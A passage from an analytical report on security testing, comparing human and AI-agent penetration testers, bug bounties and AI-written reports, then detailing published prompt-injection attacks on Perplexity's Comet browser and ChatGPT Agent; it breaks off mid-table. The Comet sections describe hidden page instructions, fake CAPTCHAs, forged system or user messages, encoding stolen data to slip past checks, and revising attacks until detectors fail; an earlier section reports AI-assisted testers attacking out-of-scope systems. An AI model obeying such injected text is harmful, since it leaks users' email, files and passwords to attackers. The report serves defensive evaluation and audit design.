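In the university study, the ten testers together found 49 flaws, about seven times as many as the average individual, who found seven. They also worked up to ten times as many hours as one tester. Because no single tester worked for 100 hours, the study cannot separate the value of another person from the value of more time.

Ten hours gave each tester only 4.5 seconds for each of the 8,000 hosts, while most penetration tests take one to two weeks, according to the paper. The professionals kept submitting findings throughout the ten hours, which suggests that they would have found more with more time. With so little time, even ten identical testers would have had little overlap in their findings if each had started in a different part of the network.

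Some of the misses do look like differences between testers. More time would not have got the professionals into the old Dell controller unless one of them had thought of a way around the browser. With another day, the tester who forgot about the directory server might have returned to it, or might have worked on something else. Lin and colleagues saw no link between the time people spent actively typing and how well they did, but this is weak evidence that more time wouldn't help, because there were only ten people and scans ran unattended.

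The IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the testers could use noisy methods without being stopped. This probably favoured the agents, which scan many machines at once. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND comparison of agents and people, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that realistic assessments now need defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

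A fair comparison would hold the total hours constant. One group of testers might each work alone for 50 hours, while another works in teams of five for ten hours each, all on fresh copies of the same network. The network should be small enough to cover in that time and contain some flaws the researchers already know about, so they can measure detection rates. A third group, in which the five testers share notes, would show how much of the benefit depends on working independently. The defenders should not know when the test is happening, and the comparison should also count the hours spent checking reports.

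The result would probably depend on the size of the system. On a network of 8,000 hosts, a client may gain as much by paying one good firm for longer as by adding testers. One tester can cover something like the company chatbot in a week and should run out of new places to look much sooner, so a second person with different methods would be worth more there.

### AI agents as testers in 2026

AI agents have become much better at breaking into networks since Lin and colleagues' experiment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, although the range's builders had not deliberately planted a way in. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2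 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) adds that it had no human assistance. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a testing firm using the public versions might do less well.

An agent needs only one route to solve a range, but a client wants to know about the others too. So these results show that the newest models can carry out a long attack, but they are little evidence of how many flaws the models would leave unreported. The attacks also have limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded at every network attack task but only 52% of the tasks that required evasion, and it never succeeded against a fully hardened target.

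Agents did worse in studies that cover slightly older models. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. Agents often did well at single stages of an attack but lost track of passwords and network routes between stages, which makes it difficult to chain exploits. On one benchmark in the review, the success rate for a whole attack was 31%. Results also vary greatly with the setting. Incalmo, which found nothing on the university network, reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments.

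The testing companies NetSPI and Synack compared 22 agent set-ups with 425 assessments by people in their training programme, on five web applications with known flaws. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the best model found 44% of the known flaws, against 49% for entry-level testers. The companies ran these tests between May and August, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. They also have an interest in the result, because they have merged and Synack's *Autonomy Was Never the Goal* presents the merger as a bet against fully automated testing.

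Their figures for people and agents together are more useful here. On one public application, experts and agents each found 23 of the 26 known types of issue, and together they found all 26. Both must have found the same 20, so the two-team estimate would be 23 × 23 / 20, or about 26.5. That is close to the actual total, but each side had already found 88% of the types, so there was little left to estimate. On a proprietary application, scanning the source code produced 87 findings against a list of 32 known issues, and a person would have had to check the other 55.

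The best evidence on how AI changes overlap comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Forty testers each had eight hours on an identical copy of one network. The researchers paired testers of similar experience and randomly gave one in each pair access to an AI coding agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fairly cheap Chinese model. The other had no AI help.

Testers with the agent had 15.3 valid findings on average, and those without it had 5.6. As groups, they found 104 and 62 distinct flaws, so the assisted testers' advantage was 2.7 times individually but only 1.7 times collectively. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since people who find more of the same flaws will overlap more. But the agent also steered them toward the same attack routes. Thirteen assisted testers reached the internal network, 12 of them through the same financial application. Two unassisted testers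 got in through the network gateway, but no assisted tester did. The unassisted group found 16 flaws that the assisted group missed, and 11 of these were high or critical.

The two groups found 120 flaws between them, including 46 that both found. That overlap gives an estimated total of 140, which leaves about 20 unseen. Yu and colleagues also ran the same AI agent with no human tester. Their full catalogue of 128 flaws implies that it found eight that none of the 40 people had reported, so at least eight of the estimated 20 unseen flaws were real. The agent made 22 valid findings but never got into the internal network. It kept working on one website, while several people told their agents to try something else.

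The extra findings came with more work for reviewers and more risk. Reviewers had three times as many findings to check from the assisted group as from the unassisted group, and they rejected about a quarter of them, compared with about a fifth of the unassisted group's. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers attacked something outside the scope, compared with two of the 20 without AI.

An AI agent can therefore be a worthwhile extra tester, especially alongside people who work without one. It adds less if the human testers already use the same agent. That is now quite likely, since 159 of the 167 practitioners in Yu and colleagues' survey had used such tools in the past year. Before hiring a second firm for its different approach, a client should ask both firms which models and agents they use and how often their testers overrule these tools.

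## Bug bounties: what a crowd of testers finds

A bug bounty can attract hundreds of testers, many more than a client would hire, and the payment records show how their findings accumulate. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, using data on rewards paid up to February 2016.

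In their model, each further find by the same person is less likely than the last: P(k+1) = βP(k), where β is a constant below 1. If β is 0.8, then of 100 people who find one flaw in a programme, 80 will find a second, 64 a third and about 13 a tenth, for an average of five each. Each person therefore contributes a limited number of findings, however long the bounty stays open.

Most real participants stopped much sooner. Maillart and colleagues fitted a curve to the payments. On that curve, the frequency of a person's kth find in one programme is proportional to k to the power −1.85, so for every 100 first finds there would be about 28 second finds, 13 third finds and only one or two tenth finds. A few people went on much longer. The paper gives the upper limit as about 40 finds in the text but 400 in a figure caption.

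The researchers take these results as support for a theory that each person has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs those can reveal, and then runs out. But participants also had a financial reason to leave. Later finds in a programme earned more, but not enough to make up for their rarity, so the expected payoff from staying kept falling. The expected payoff rose slightly for people who moved between programmes. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing one. A firm paid by the day doesn't have this incentive to leave, so these figures probably exaggerate how quickly a contracted tester runs out of findings.

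Across the programmes, the rate of discovery fell roughly as time since launch to the power −0.4. By that formula, the tenth week brings about 40% as many finds as the first week, and the last week of the year about 21%. The decline is slow enough that a second year would still bring about half as many finds as the first year. Some programmes did not follow this pattern. Twitter's finds, for example, came in at an almost constant rate.

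Programmes with more participants had slightly more finds per person. Total finds rose with the number of participants to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many people had about 2.14 times as many finds. But a large company's bounty attracts more people and also covers more software with flaws in it, so this does not show that adding people to a given system produces increasing returns. The data also cover only paid rewards, so they seem to leave out people who looked and found nothing. If only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, every participant in the data must have added at least one new flaw. The university network test was less biased in favour of extra testers because it included all ten professionals, whatever they found, and the tenth still added about four new flaws.

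Maillart and colleagues advise companies to recruit new participants instead of working harder to keep successful ones. They also suggest publicising major software updates, which give people something new to examine. For a client that already has a contracted firm, this favours hiring a new one if the system has not changed and the first firm has had time to cover it. If the system has just changed a lot, the first firm also has new places to look, and it already knows how the rest works.

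### The prolific few and everyone else

Other data on bounties seem to support relying on a small number of very good testers. *Fixing a Hole*, by Ellis, Huang and colleagues, covers 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's own programme over 45 months. It concludes that an elite few produce the most reports and the best ones, and that bounties should be designed to attract them. Trail of Bits, a security firm that sells consulting work, goes further in *On Bounties and Boffins* and suggests hiring these people directly as consultants.

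The figures it reproduces are less one-sided. The most productive 7% of participants, who had at least ten paid finds each, made 1,622 paid finds, while the other 93% made 2,523. On average, a person in the top group made about eight and a half times as many as a person outside it, but the group still made only 39% of all paid finds. A company that invited only these people could lose up to 61% of its findings. The actual loss would be smaller, because the top group would have found some of the same flaws later. It would also be less serious if the top group reported most of the critical flaws, as the study found.

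Marten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, told Infosecurity Magazine that the study used only a fragment of the company's data (*Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*). He agreed that the best participants are far more productive than newcomers, but said many newcomers improve quickly. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the study, replied that the "myth of 'many eyes'" was convenient but untrue.

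These results are largely consistent with those of Maillart and colleagues, whose data also contain a few very productive people and many who found one or two flaws. Both groups are useful, but a company opening a bounty for its chatbot doesn't know in advance who will be in the top 7%.

Research on code review gives some support to Moussouris's criticism of "many eyes". A 2014 analysis covered 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size, while the risk was lower for files whose reviewers had previously worked on security fixes.

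Extra reviewers probably don't make code worse. Developers are likely to ask more people to review a file if it is complicated, changes often or handles something dangerous, and file size captures only part of this. Reviewers might also take less care when they know others are looking. The result for experienced reviewers is harder to attribute to how files are assigned, because a sensible project would give them its riskiest files, which should make their files look worse. Choosing reviewers for their security experience therefore looks more promising than adding more reviewers.

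### A bounty or a contracted firm

| | Bounty | Contracted firm |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Participants choose what to attack | The scope lists what the firm must examine |
| Access | Usually the same as any outsider's | Can include code, permissions and test accounts |
| Confidentiality | Programme rules, for people the company may never have met | A contract with known staff |
| Payment for finding nothing | None | The full fee |

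The last row explains much of the first. A participant who spends a week on a well-built login page may earn nothing, so it makes sense to look for quick finds elsewhere. A firm is paid to examine the login page whether or not it finds a flaw, and it can record that check in its report to the client.

Bounties are cheap for companies partly because participants aren't paid for unsuccessful work. For *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed participants, whom they describe as insecure gig workers. According to Trail of Bits, even the top seven people in Facebook's programme averaged only $34,255 a year from it. *Fixing a Hole* suggests invitation-only programmes and grants that pay good testers even if they find nothing. Trail of Bits points out that this is not very different from hiring a firm.

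Access matters more for the company chatbot than for open-source software, because outsiders can read open-source code but cannot see the chatbot's permission settings. A public bounty also gives strangers permission to attack a system that holds customer records, which strengthens the case for giving them a test copy instead.

A bug bounty is more useful after a contracted test than instead of one. The testing firm can cover the whole scope and find the obvious flaws for a fixed fee, and the crowd can then contribute methods the firm did not think of. If the bounty comes first, the company will pay separately for each obvious flaw and spend time sorting duplicate reports.

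### What a report is worth

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that the most important question in judging a bounty is whether an attacker would have found the flaw before someone else reported it, which a count of valid reports leaves out. Roughly, the risk that a report removes is the harm an attack would cause multiplied by the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw first.

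Suppose a tester reports a chatbot flaw that exposes all customer records. An attack would cost the company $500,000, and an attacker had a 20% chance of exploiting the flaw before anyone else reported it, so the report removes $100,000 of expected loss. Another tester reports 50 obscure flaws, each of which would cost $10,000 if exploited and has a 1% chance of exploitation. Together, these reports remove $5,000 of expected loss. If the company's own engineers were about to find the first flaw anyway, and the attacker's chance was only 1%, the first report would also be worth $5,000.

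Nobody can observe these chances directly, so Atefi and colleagues measured how often a second person independently reported the same flaw. They used 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox. In the versions that ordinary users run, people rediscovered 8.6% of Chromium's vulnerabilities and 9.3% of Firefox's. Rediscovery was most common in the first few days, which suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and many others can stay hidden for a long time.

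A rediscovery rate of about 9% is too high to support, in general, the argument by some security researchers that looking for flaws does little good. They argue that attackers almost never find the same flaws, so a repair mainly shows them where to look. The rate would probably be higher if repairs didn't shorten the time in which a second person could report a flaw. But it is also low enough that many reports must concern flaws no attacker would have found soon. The measure assumes that attackers search in much the same way as bounty participants, which may not be true.

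Atefi and colleagues identified 37 vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All 37 affected the version of Chromium that ordinary users run, compared with 79% of outside reports. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that outside reporters rarely mentioned. These numbers are small and exclude attacks that nobody noticed or that earlier reports prevented. Still, they are a reason for companies to pay more for reports of the kinds of flaws that attackers use.

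The same data offer better evidence for having independent testers at all, because outsiders and in-house teams found different kinds of flaws. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, checked whether this was only because the two groups examined different versions of Chromium. The difference remained within the version for ordinary users, where 43% of the flaws that Google's staff found by hand were errors in handling blocks of memory, compared with 22% of those from outsiders. Outsiders found more problems in the user interface.

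### AI-written reports

Someone has to check the reports a bounty brings in, and AI models have made them much easier to write. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had considered its bounty a success since it began in 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", which typically described flaws that did not exist. About 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities.

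Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended its bounty in January 2026, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that the project later returned to HackerOne without offering money.

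The reports then improved sharply. By April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. That is roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities a week. Almost every report now involved AI, so AI had not been the whole problem. Removing the reward probably discouraged people from sending in guesses, but the models had also improved, and curl's case doesn't show how much each change contributed. Some testers evidently don't need a reward; the research on Perplexity's Comet browser was also unpaid.

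Good reports can overwhelm a small team too. Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so they could rest. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. They confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. A single report from the same service in September was more useful than those 45, because it revealed one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

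Google was still struggling with invalid reports in October. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products because of a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that Google had already complained in March about invented and trivial flaws. Unlike curl, Google was still paying for reports. This fits the idea that money attracts bad reports, but two programmes are not much evidence.

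The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software, also paused submissions, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). HackerOne, which runs it, saw submissions across its platform rise 76% in the year to March 2026. The share that described real vulnerabilities held at 25%, so the number of real ones must also have risen by about 76%, but companies still had to reject three bad reports for each real one. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes AI tools that filter submissions and stricter vetting of participants.

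AI may also make the crowd less varied. Stenberg noticed very detailed duplicates among curl's new reports, which is consistent with many people running similar models on the same code. Less variety weakens Maillart and colleagues' case for recruiting more people, because it assumes that each person brings different skills. The company could also run such a model itself before opening the bounty.

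Bounties also have to define what counts as a flaw in an AI product. Google (2026) has added reward categories for problems in AI features to its Chrome bounty. For the company chatbot, it would be better to pay for what an attacker can do with a prompt injection, such as open another customer's record, than for every new wording that works.

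## Perplexity's Comet browser: a paid audit before launch and outside research after it

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched the Comet browser on 9 July 2025. Three months earlier, it had paid Trail of Bits to attack the browser's AI assistant. Researchers whom Perplexity had not hired began publishing attacks in August, and new attacks were still appearing in September 2026. Trail of Bits did not publish its findings until February 2026, so the researchers who published before then probably did not know what the audit had covered.

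The assistant sits in a sidebar. It can read the page on screen, search the browsing history, click, type and open other pages. Perplexity advertises it for "everything that can be delegated, from wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries", according to *Comet*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that to use the advanced features, users must let Perplexity view their screens, send email, access their contacts and change their calendars.

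The assistant also works inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Once someone has signed in to Gmail, the browser holds a token that Gmail accepts in place of the password. Ordinary browsers stop a script on one website from using that access to read another site's data. Comet's assistant can open Gmail and read the page as the user would, without breaking this rule. Anyone who gets the assistant to follow their instructions can therefore reach whatever the user can. The Index's reviewers never saw Comet stop to ask for approval, although the user can pause it at any time.

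### From a threat model to a scope

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes how the firm first divided the system into two main trust zones, the user's computer (with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data) and Perplexity's servers (which hosted the chat and agent sessions). The testers then looked at the assistant's tools, such as those for fetching a web address, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history, and treated each as a path for data to move between the zones.

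The tool for fetching web addresses shows why this helps. It can send the user's email out as part of a web address, as in the image attack that Rey describes, even though it seems only to bring information in. A tester who only chatted with the assistant might never think of this.

A client can turn such a map into an audit scope by answering four questions. The questions don't come from Trail of Bits, but the answers are the same for all of its published exploits.

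| Question | Answer in the published exploits |
|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | The user's Gmail messages |
| What does the attacker control? | A website |
| What does the user do? | Asks the assistant to summarise a page on it |
| What counts as success? | The messages reach the attacker's server |

The last answer is especially useful because engineers can check whether the messages arrived without debating whether the assistant "misbehaved", and they can repeat the test on later versions of the browser.

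The testers built five exploits from four techniques. In the first, they put instructions on a web page for how the assistant should summarise it. On one page, they claimed that the text was split into several pieces, which the assistant had to collect from different addresses and join. One address led to Gmail, so the user's email became one of the pieces.

The second technique was a fake security check. One page imitated a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from programs, and got the assistant to copy text from another page as proof. That page also led to Gmail. The third technique presented the attacker's text as an official system message, and the fourth presented it as a message from the user. In one exploit, a fake user message gave the assistant permission to share personal information with the attacker's site, and a second page then used that permission.

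One result was very sensitive to wording. A fake system warning with three accidental spelling mistakes fooled the assistant, but when the testers corrected the mistakes, it recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. An engineer who had tried only the corrected version would have concluded that Comet was safe from this attack. Trail of Bits says that the assistant "often" obeyed some kinds of text but gives no success rates, which makes later comparison harder.

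Trail of Bits made five recommendations:

1. Build a threat model that covers the AI from the start, before deployment.
2. Treat system instructions, user requests and outside content as separate levels of trust.
3. Keep a library of prompt injection attacks and run it regularly.
4. Give the assistant only the permissions it needs.
5. Validate and monitor what goes into the model, as with any other untrusted input.

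Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in the same post that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no third-party testing of Comet because nobody had published the audit. It also notes that Perplexity had not documented its safety evaluation methods or results for the browser. A company has good reasons to keep a report private while attackers could still use it, but an unpublished audit doesn't help users choose a browser.

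### What outsiders found after launch

Most of the outside researchers had something to gain from finding flaws. Brave makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant, while the other companies below sell security products. Trail of Bits had the opposite incentive because Perplexity was its client. The demonstrations and Perplexity's fixes are better evidence than anyone's description of how serious a flaw was.

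Brave reported its first attack on Comet 16 days after the launch. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account. The Trail of Bits exploits required the attacker to own a website, but this attack could use any site that accepts comments.

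Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August the attack appeared to be patched, and Brave published its account a week later. Further testing showed that Perplexity had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the vulnerability. Both accounts could be right if Perplexity had blocked the original attack but not some variations of it.

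Guardio's *Scamlexity*, also from August, began with ordinary scams. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* points out that Guardio makes a browser extension for catching scams. Guardio's researchers made a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused, in others it asked the user to complete the checkout, and in others it entered the saved address and card details and bought the watch. It also followed a link in a fake bank email to a real phishing page and helped the user fill in the login form.

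Guardio's third test used a fake CAPTCHA with invisible text giving the assistant permission to solve this one itself. The assistant clicked the button and downloaded a file, which was harmless in the test. Guardio reports no response from Perplexity to any of the three tests.

The security company LayerX found that an attacker could target Comet's assistant without a malicious web page, because Comet let a link start a conversation with the assistant and the link could contain the attacker's request. If the user clicked it, the assistant could search its memory and connected accounts, then send the results to the attacker. Perplexity had checks to stop sensitive data from leaving, but LayerX got past them by having the assistant encode the data first. LayerX's head of security research, Michelle Levy, called this encoding "trivial" in The Hacker News (2025).

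LayerX reported the attack on 27 August and published it in October. Perplexity replied that it could see no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That is hard to reconcile with LayerX's demonstrations, in which a link led the assistant to send emails and calendar invitations. LayerX reports no fix. By contrast, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), which describes hidden prompts that made Comet display phishing links, notes that Perplexity later reassessed that flaw and raised its classification.

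Brave's second attack, described in Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice the text, but Comet extracted it from the user's screenshot and passed it to the model along with the user's question. Brave reported the attack to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October without mentioning a fix.

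A dispute with the security company SquareX was harder to settle. SquareX said a hidden interface in Comet could run commands on the user's computer. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, Perplexity calls this "entirely false", because a user would have to turn on developer mode and install the malicious software by hand. SquareX replied that three outside researchers had reproduced its attack and that Perplexity had since quietly disabled it. Such an update could have been a repair or just a precaution. An independent tester chosen by both sides could have checked whether the attack needed the user's consent.

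### The finds of 2026

In March, *PerplexedBrowser*, by the security company Zenity, described an attack that began with a calendar invitation. When a user asked Comet to accept the meeting, hidden instructions made the assistant read files on the user's computer and send them to the attacker in under a minute. Zenity (2026) also demonstrated a way to reach passwords stored in the password manager 1Password.

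Zenity had reported its findings on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity blocked the route to local files before publication, according to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. The fix apparently worked, at least against the attack Zenity had shown. The Decoder reports that 1Password also released fixes, but that some of the two companies' protections were optional and the default set-up was still exposed.

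Guardio then tested Comet again with a tool that recorded the assistant's input, its clicks and its explanations for its decisions. The researchers used the assistant's reasoning to weaken its safeguards and got it to fall for a phishing scam in under four minutes, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*.

In June, LayerX got AI browsers, including Comet, to act as if they were playing a game with its own rules (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools it tested leaked data, and most of their makers had not fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack that uses a malicious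 browser extension to target agents in several browsers, including Comet.

| Party and date | Route in | Perplexity's response | Compared with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, tested April 2025 | Text on the attacker's website | Says it closed the gaps before launch | |
| Brave, August 2025 | Hidden text in a public comment | Fixes fell short twice | Variant |
| Guardio, August 2025 | Fake shop, phishing email | None reported | Different problem |
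| Guardio, August 2025 | Hidden text in a fake CAPTCHA | None reported | Variant |
| LayerX, October 2025 | A request inside a link | Rejected the report | New flaw |
| Brave, October 2025 | Faint text in a screenshot | No fix reported | Variant |
| Zenity, March 2026 | Calendar invitation | Blocked access to local files | Variant with a longer reach |
| Guardio, 2026 | Scam pages that exploit the assistant's reasoning | None reported | Different problem |
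| LayerX, June 2026 | Fake game | No fix by Perplexity reported | Variant |
| BragJack, September 2026 | Malicious browser extension | None reported | New flaw |

### New flaws or old ones

The last column of the table depends on whether a browser that never followed instructions in outside content would have stopped the attack. Such a browser would have stopped both of Brave's attacks, Guardio's fake CAPTCHA, Zenity's invitation and probably the fake game. These attacks are variants of what Trail of Bits had shown before launch. Guardio's CAPTCHA is the closest match, since Trail of Bits had also used a fake CAPTCHA.

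Such a browser would still have been vulnerable to LayerX's link. Marking web pages as untrusted would not have helped, because the attacker's words arrived where Comet expected the user's question. This is a separate flaw, and perhaps an easier one to fix, because Comet could ask the user before acting on a request from a link. A malicious extension is also a separate problem, because the user has already let it into the browser. In the fake shop, the assistant failed to notice a scam that involved no hidden instructions, so a test limited to prompt injection would not cover it.

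It is less clear whether any of the later attacks used features that Perplexity added after the audit. The screenshot tool and the route to local files may be examples, but the version that Trail of Bits tested may already have had both. Either way, the published exploits cover only a small part of what the assistant could do. An attacker's text can come from a web page, an image, a link, an email, a calendar invitation or an extension, and the target might be email, saved card details, local files or stored passwords. Of these 24 combinations, the five published exploits cover only one, web page to email. A scope that listed the combinations would at least show the client which ones nobody had tested.

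Comet also shows how much the overlap between testers depends on what counts as one flaw. If "the assistant obeys text on web pages" is a single flaw, then Trail of Bits, Brave and Guardio all found it, and the two-team estimate of remaining flaws would be low. If each attack route is a separate flaw, their findings barely overlap and the estimate would be very high. Counting by underlying flaw is more useful for deciding what to redesign, while counting by route is more useful for deciding what to block this week.

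### Why a known weakness was still there

Perplexity's security team explained in a post of 22 October 2025, which PPC Land quotes, that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". Outside experts largely agree. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, thinks there is no way to block these attacks as a class with current language models, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent them. Brave also found a similar weakness in another AI browser, Fellou, where asking the assistant to visit a malicious page was enough to trigger the attack.

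Browser makers' choices probably still matter. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports a test in which four of seven popular AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks on personal data, while the other three apparently resisted them.

Perplexity explains why hidden text can fool the model, but not why a fooled model could open Gmail while summarising a web page, which summaries rarely require. If Comet had restricted the assistant to the current website during a summary, all five audit exploits and Brave's Reddit attack would have failed, even if the text had fooled the model. Brave similarly recommended separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

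This restriction would make Comet slightly less useful, for instance when an article links to a report that the user also wants summarised. It would not have stopped Zenity's attack, because the user had asked the assistant to deal with a meeting, which can reasonably involve opening links and accounts. Perplexity markets Comet as a way to manage inboxes, so it can't block inbox access for every task. Part of the risk therefore comes from the features Perplexity chose to offer, and no auditor could have removed it without changing the product.

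### Fixing one attack and fixing its class

Engineers could defend against the fake CAPTCHA in four ways. They could block its exact wording, which would stop almost nothing else. They could train a detector to recognise fake security checks, which might also have caught Guardio's version. They could try to make the model distrust everything it reads on a page, which would help with most of the variants but not reliably. Or they could stop the assistant from opening other accounts during a summary, which works even when the model is fooled. Perplexity's block on local files was a fix of this last kind. Later attackers could hide their instructions somewhere other than a calendar invitation, but the assistant still couldn't open the files by the route Zenity used.

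Perplexity also built a detector, BrowseSafe, which catches 91% of prompt injections, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. An attacker who tries ten different injections would still probably get at least one past it. The security company Lasso got 36% of its attempts past the detector within hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. An injection that gets through only works if the model follows it. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes that detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any class of them, and that even a small failure rate is too high for an agent with access to email or banking.

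Perplexity's researchers have since tested whether agents that resist a specific attack also resist variations of it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set around more than 32,000 prompt injections from live web pages that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers tried a sample on seven AI models acting as agents in a closed test environment. With their original wording, the attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. The researchers then let other AI models study each failure and revise the attack, for up to 64 attempts per task.

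Some of the increase could have come just from trying more often. The last column below shows the most that 64 tries with the original wording could have achieved, calculated with the formula for repeated attempts.

| Model | Original attack | After up to 64 attempts with revisions | Limit for repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 27% |
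| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 32% |

Revising the attacks must have helped a great deal against GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, while repeating them might be enough to explain the increase against Sonnet 5. The danger to a client is much the same either way, since real attackers can do both. A retest that replayed the original attacks once would have passed GPT-5.5 on more than 99% of the tasks, even though a persistent attacker could succeed on about two thirds of them.

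Attacks succeeded less often when they had to change something such as a file or a message than when they only had to change the assistant's answer. For Sonnet 5, the success rates were 8% and 41% respectively. Models also followed attacks they were able to recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged it as an attack when the researchers separately asked it to check the page. Zenity saw something similar in Comet, which in one case displayed a warning only after the data had gone.

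A stricter detector also flags more harmless pages by mistake. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model at spotting injections, wrongly flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages. Perplexity's new specialised detector wrongly flagged 1% to 7%, depending on the page's format. If Comet blocked every flagged page, even Perplexity's detector could interrupt an ordinary day's browsing several times.

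A retest of the whole class should therefore keep the original exploit's goal, such as sending a user's email to an outside server, and let the testers change everything else, revising each attack after it fails. If the engineers have restricted what the assistant can reach, the testers can check those restrictions more directly by giving the assistant the malicious instruction themselves, as if the injection had worked, and seeing whether the browser still stops it.

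## ChatGPT Agent: two government institutes test the same product

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025, eight days after Perplexity launched Comet. The two products do similar tasks, but ChatGPT Agent works in a browser on a remote computer that OpenAI runs. It can also execute code and read the user's files in services such as Google Drive. To let it use an account, users log in to the website inside the remote browser, so anyone who takes control of the agent may be able to use that account too.

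The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both tested ChatGPT Agent. CAISI looked for flaws that would let an outsider attack the user, while UK AISI looked for ways a user could get the agent to help make a biological weapon.

### What testers had done by the launch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, describes human red teaming on prompt injection and biological risk. For prompt injection, several organisations that specialise in cybersecurity testing worked in parallel with OpenAI's own testers, focusing on attacks that could steal data. OpenAI does not name the organisations or describe their attacks, to avoid giving attackers a guide. That is reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each organisation added.

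The card does report how often the model ignored malicious or irrelevant instructions on web pages. Operator was OpenAI's earlier browsing agent.

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Operator (o3 version) |
|---|---|---|
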